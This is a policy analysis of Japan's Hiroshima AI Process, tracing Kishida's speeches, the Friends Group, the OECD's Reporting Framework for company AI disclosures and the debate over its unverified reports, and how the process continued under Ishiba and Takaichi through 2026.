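In the English translations, Kishida described the origin of the process in different ways. He told the UN in September 2023 that "we launched" it at the Hiroshima summit. In Kyoto three weeks later, he said "I proposed the creation" of it and that the leaders had agreed, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. In Paris he said "I launched the Hiroshima AI Process", and in his Seoul message he said "the G7 launched" it under Japan's presidency.

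The Kyoto version is the most accurate, because it mentions the other leaders' consent. "I launched" leaves out everybody else.

The Japanese texts give less support than the English translations to the view that Kishida, who was in trouble at home, claimed more credit each time in the sequence up to Paris. Japanese sentences often have no stated subject, and the sentence about the launch in the 2023 UN address published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan has none, so the translator supplied "we". In Paris, Kishida explicitly used the word for "I". In the Japanese version of the Seoul message, also published by the ministry, he spoke of a process launched "in the G7" while Japan held the chair. He reserved "I" for the Friends Group, which he said he had launched in Paris.

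The clearest contrast is between two texts written 19 days apart. Perhaps his speechwriters thought it tactless to claim credit for the whole process in front of the leaders who had agreed to it, since most of the G7 took part in the Seoul session. Or they may have shifted the personal credit to the newer achievement, the Friends Group. His claim to that credit is reasonable, as he announced the group at an event his government hosted, though officials must have recruited the 49 members beforehand.

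### New York in September

Kishida returned to New York in September 2024 for the UN's Summit of the Future, where governments adopted a Global Digital Compact on cooperation in digital technology. The summit was a good occasion to promote the Hiroshima process because about three-quarters of the UN's members were outside the Friends Group and digital technology was already on the agenda.

Kishida did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in his speech to the Summit of the Future on 22 September. *Address by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Summit of the Future* (Kishida, 2024) made five points: the rule of law, human dignity, investment in people, nuclear disarmament and reform of the Security Council. He mentioned AI once, near the end, when he referred to the opportunities and risks of "digital technologies including AI". *Address by Prime Minister Kishida at the Summit of the Future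 (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024) does not mention AI.

Lack of time does not fully explain the omission, because in the same short speech he promoted a different group of friends, the "Friends of FMCT", which supports the fissile material treaty he had promoted there in 2023. He hosted the group's launch in New York the next day. He also recalled the Hiroshima summit, but as the place where he had discussed the rule of law with other leaders. As in 2023, he used his time at the UN to promote disarmament.

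Kazuyuki Yamazaki, Japan's ambassador to the UN, read Kishida's address to the General Assembly on his behalf on 28 September. In *Address by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Seventy-Ninth Session*, Kishida called for "inclusive governance with shared responsibility" and devoted a three-sentence paragraph to AI. He repeated that the world urgently needed international governance of the technology, said that Japan had been working through the Hiroshima AI Process, and promised that it would keep contributing to discussions at the UN. The UN's summary of the address also mentioned the process.

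The address gave AI three sentences, up from one the year before. It also raised lethal autonomous weapons, a danger Kishida had not mentioned in Kyoto or Paris. Japan intended to help write international rules on these weapons, but he discussed them under disarmament, separately from the Hiroshima process. Nuclear weapons again got more space than AI, with four paragraphs.

The address did not mention the Friends Group. It was Kishida's last statement to the General Assembly as prime minister, and he left office three days later.

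## The process after Kishida left office, October 2024 to December 2026

Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister on 1 October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba a year later. By March 2026 the Friends Group had grown from 49 members to 66, and companies had begun to publish accounts of how they applied the Code of Conduct.

The plan for these accounts dates from Kishida's time in office. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital ministers committed to monitoring the code, and their working group asked the OECD to work out how, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD (2024) announced a pilot that July.

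### How an organisation files a report

The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025 (OECD, 2025). Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and security to the labelling of AI-generated content, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most questions were open-ended, with no page limit, and organisations could describe either a single model or the whole company.

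An organisation has to be in an eligible country, answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff check that the country is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, then publish the report in full. They do not verify the answers, so they would probably learn of a false one only if somebody else exposed it. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* adds that organisations must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may delist an organisation that misses this deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report.

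### Who has filed

The first report on the OECD's list is dated 15 February 2025 and came from MGOIT, a Romanian organisation. By 23 April there were 19 reports, seven from Japan and six from the United States, including those by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls the submitters "19 companies", but one is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The total for the year reached 25, including a report Amazon filed in October.

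On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that build models, those that build applications on those models, and those that only deploy AI, so each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. The OECD (2026) says the new version is also simpler to fill in and takes account of AI agents. The changes respond to complaints from the first round, when companies were unsure whether to write as developers or deployers, and small firms often lacked the staff or information to answer.

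More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list showed 35 reports for the year, but fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged were on it. Mistral AI, a French developer of large models, was among those missing. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had reported in 2025 and pledged again, but had not filed a second report. Meta, whose president of global affairs had discussed the draft code on stage in Kyoto, has never filed a report.

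Most of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026 were smaller or less involved in building advanced AI than earlier participants. An exception was Cohere, a Canadian company that builds its own large models. Ten of the 19 were French, probably because France held the G7 presidency that year. They included the Paris transport operator RATP.

### The argument over unverified reports

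*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk disclosure by 200 of the world's largest companies, calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". This is accurate and consistent with the OECD's own disclaimer, which states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

The OECD argues that the framework builds trust and spreads good practice by having companies publish comparable information, but the information in the first round was not very comparable. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models and ten mixed the two. Many companies described testing programmes without giving error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the big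 developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to documents they had published elsewhere.

Bogen and colleagues still concluded that the framework had value. Preparing a report can help a company find gaps in its procedures and decide who is responsible for what, and business customers can use the report to compare suppliers. The evidence for the internal benefits comes largely from the companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also donate to Brookings, and a co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, although the study's criticisms suggest that these ties did not bias it in the companies' favor.

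Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which began as voluntary disclosure in inconsistent formats. A common framework followed in 2017, and regulators later built on it. When the UK made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The comparison supports starting with a shared questionnaire, because regulators need something to standardise. But the emissions cuts they cite followed compulsory reporting, so they are weak evidence of what the Hiroshima framework can achieve while companies are free to ignore it.

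Data from Saeri and colleagues also suggest that companies will disclose the more familiar risks if they can choose what to report. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 85% publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that are not publicly listed. Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to include questions about which risks companies face and which measures address each one.

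The legal scholars Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa anticipated much of this debate in their 2024 CSIS report *Shaping Global AI Governance*. They argued that a code without legal force can still matter, because companies may refer to it in contracts and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. But they found the code too vague to be useful guidance, and recommended a standard format for transparency reports, common audit procedures and certification of high-risk systems. The OECD has since delivered a version of the reporting format, but nobody has added audits or certification to the process.

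CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that the code also influenced binding law. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's AI Act told CSIS that the code had directly inspired some sections, including transparency obligations in Article 52. Their account deserves some weight because they helped write the law. But the European Commission had already put transparency obligations in Article 52 of its 2021 proposal, two years before the code, so the code can at most have shaped later changes.

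### Two meetings in Tokyo

Ishiba's government held the Friends Group's first in-person meeting on 27 and 28 February 2025. Members presented their AI policies, and Japan launched the Partners Community. Half of its 16 founding members were Japanese companies or agencies, and the others included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. One of the community's main jobs was to persuade more companies to file reports, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

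In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ishiba (2025) promised to strengthen the group and announced a bill that would help make Japan the "friendliest country in the world" for developing and using AI. The resulting AI Promotion Act came fully into effect that September. It commits Japan to helping make international norms. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* expects Japan to do this through the Hiroshima process and other forums.

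The second meeting took place on 15 and 16 March 2026, under Takaichi, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Of the group's 66 members at the time, 34 took part, including Japan. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank. Four of these were South-East Asian (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia), and Japan was the only one from the G7. Attendance was higher among the partners, with 32 of 38 taking part, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

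Rich countries dominate the group somewhat less as it has grown. Kishida's founding list had no African members, but Kenya and Nigeria had joined by January 2026. However, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations could not file reports, because eligibility depended on ties to the OECD or GPAI. The 13 included Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, as well as Laos, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, which had been members since the launch. Three of the 13 were EU states, whose position was unclear.

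The meeting produced the *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026*, a list of voluntary projects for the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided it between governance and the practical use of AI. A few of the projects are quite specific:

- Singapore and Japan will compare the Code of Conduct with the AI guide of the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN).
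- SaferAI, a European non-profit, will hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems.
- The World Bank and Japan's communications ministry will run courses on AI skills and infrastructure for member countries.

Many other entries describe things companies were doing anyway. For example, Autodesk lists the AI transparency cards it has already published, and Salesforce lists its free online courses. Of the 66 governments, only Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt lead a project.

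### What became of the Paris promises

Kishida made four promises in Paris in May 2024 that can be compared with the position in late 2026:

| Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work with the Friends Group to implement the principles and code | partly kept: two meetings, an action plan and a reporting system, but no duties for members |
| Cooperate so that people everywhere can benefit from safe AI | under way: training and workshops, with no measured results yet |
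| Set up a GPAI centre in Tokyo and support its experts' projects | kept: the centre exists and is active |
| Support technology that verifies who produced a piece of content | unproven: the Action Plan includes no Japanese project of this kind |

Yuko Harayama, the head of the Tokyo centre, summed up the discussions at the first Friends Group meeting and moderated a session at the second. Under the Action Plan, the centre and its counterparts in Canada and France share knowledge about using AI and help set up student communities in the Global South. Kishida had instead spoken of technology demonstrations.

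The plan's closest item to originator verification is a seminar proposed by the American software company Adobe on Content Credentials, a system for attaching information about a file's origin to the file itself. The system has much the same purpose as the technology Kishida recommended, but the initiative is Adobe's. Japan may still be funding such technology at home, outside the Friends Group. The Reporting Framework's section on content authentication is only a partial substitute, since organisations use it to report how they label AI-generated content.

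### What G7 leaders and Takaichi have said

At Kishida's last G7 summit, in Italy in June 2024, the leaders still gave the process prominent support. They welcomed the backing it had won outside the group and recognised the importance of advancing its results, according to *G-7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour*. A year later in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders listed the Friends Group among initiatives for helping developing countries with AI. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained that the leaders had mostly left out the governance of leading models, which the G7 had once pioneered.

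The leaders were still interested in AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted six AI commitments at the Hiroshima summit, 25 in Italy and 47 in Kananaskis, but found that the emphasis in 2025 had moved away from risks. This shift hurt the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had set up largely to manage those risks.

By 2026 the G7 was discussing AI's risks again. In May, the digital ministers welcomed the revised Reporting Framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. In June, at Evian in France, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors for help with the most advanced models, according to the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They wanted finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity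 and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the leaders also mentioned the Hiroshima process at Evian, but they gave this new work to other officials.

Takaichi has been a more reliable supporter. In February 2026 she used a video message to the AI Impact Summit in India to announce the Friends Group's March meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. In her message to the Tokyo meeting, *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), she named the process and said that "we", meaning Japan, had taken the initiative to launch it. She did not mention Kishida, and neither had Ishiba. Heads of government normally credit their country when speaking to foreign guests, but Takaichi did mention her own role in 2016.

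At Evian she again told the other leaders that Japan had led international discussions through the process. She also raised the serious risks of frontier AI and the security of banks, telecommunications and electricity. She said Japan hoped to host an AI summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

On 9 November 2026 Takaichi took part online in a French-hosted meeting on AI security, where she warned of cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Kishida had not raised either danger in his Kyoto keynote or his Paris side-event speech. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) covers her call for international cooperation and her plan for a summit in Japan but does not mention the Hiroshima process, though a short news report could easily leave out a passing reference.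 Still, the summit would give her an AI initiative of her own, and she may come to promote it ahead of the one she inherited.

There are no known public statements by Kishida about the process since he left office. He may have made one that attracted little attention, but the process has evidently not depended on his continued advocacy.

### Why the process survived

The process may have survived because established institutions ran it. Japan's communications ministry organised both Tokyo meetings and leads or co-leads five of the Action Plan's seven lines of work. The OECD runs the Reporting Framework at the G7's request, and would have continued to do so whoever was prime minister of Japan. The process may also have survived because it requires so little that nobody has a reason to leave. Friends Group members have no duties, and a company that ignores its pledge to report faces no penalty.

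The second explanation, low demands, accounts well for the membership figures but not for the officials' continued work. With low demands alone, the process would probably have survived only as a phrase in communiqués. But while leaders gave it less prominence in 2025 than in 2024, officials in Tokyo and Paris expanded it, revised the questionnaire and recruited new members. The institutions therefore seem to have kept the process active, and its low demands made it easy for others to go along.

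Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, gives a more flattering account in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. She argues that years of questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. The claim about vocabulary is plausible, but the first reports give less support to the claim about practices because companies answered the same questions so differently.

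The process might have much less support if it demanded more. According to Bogen and colleagues, when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the organisations that had volunteered to take part and filed reports, they met objections to their proposal to rank or score them. Bogen and colleagues suggest milder pressure, with governments and large customers counting a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding.
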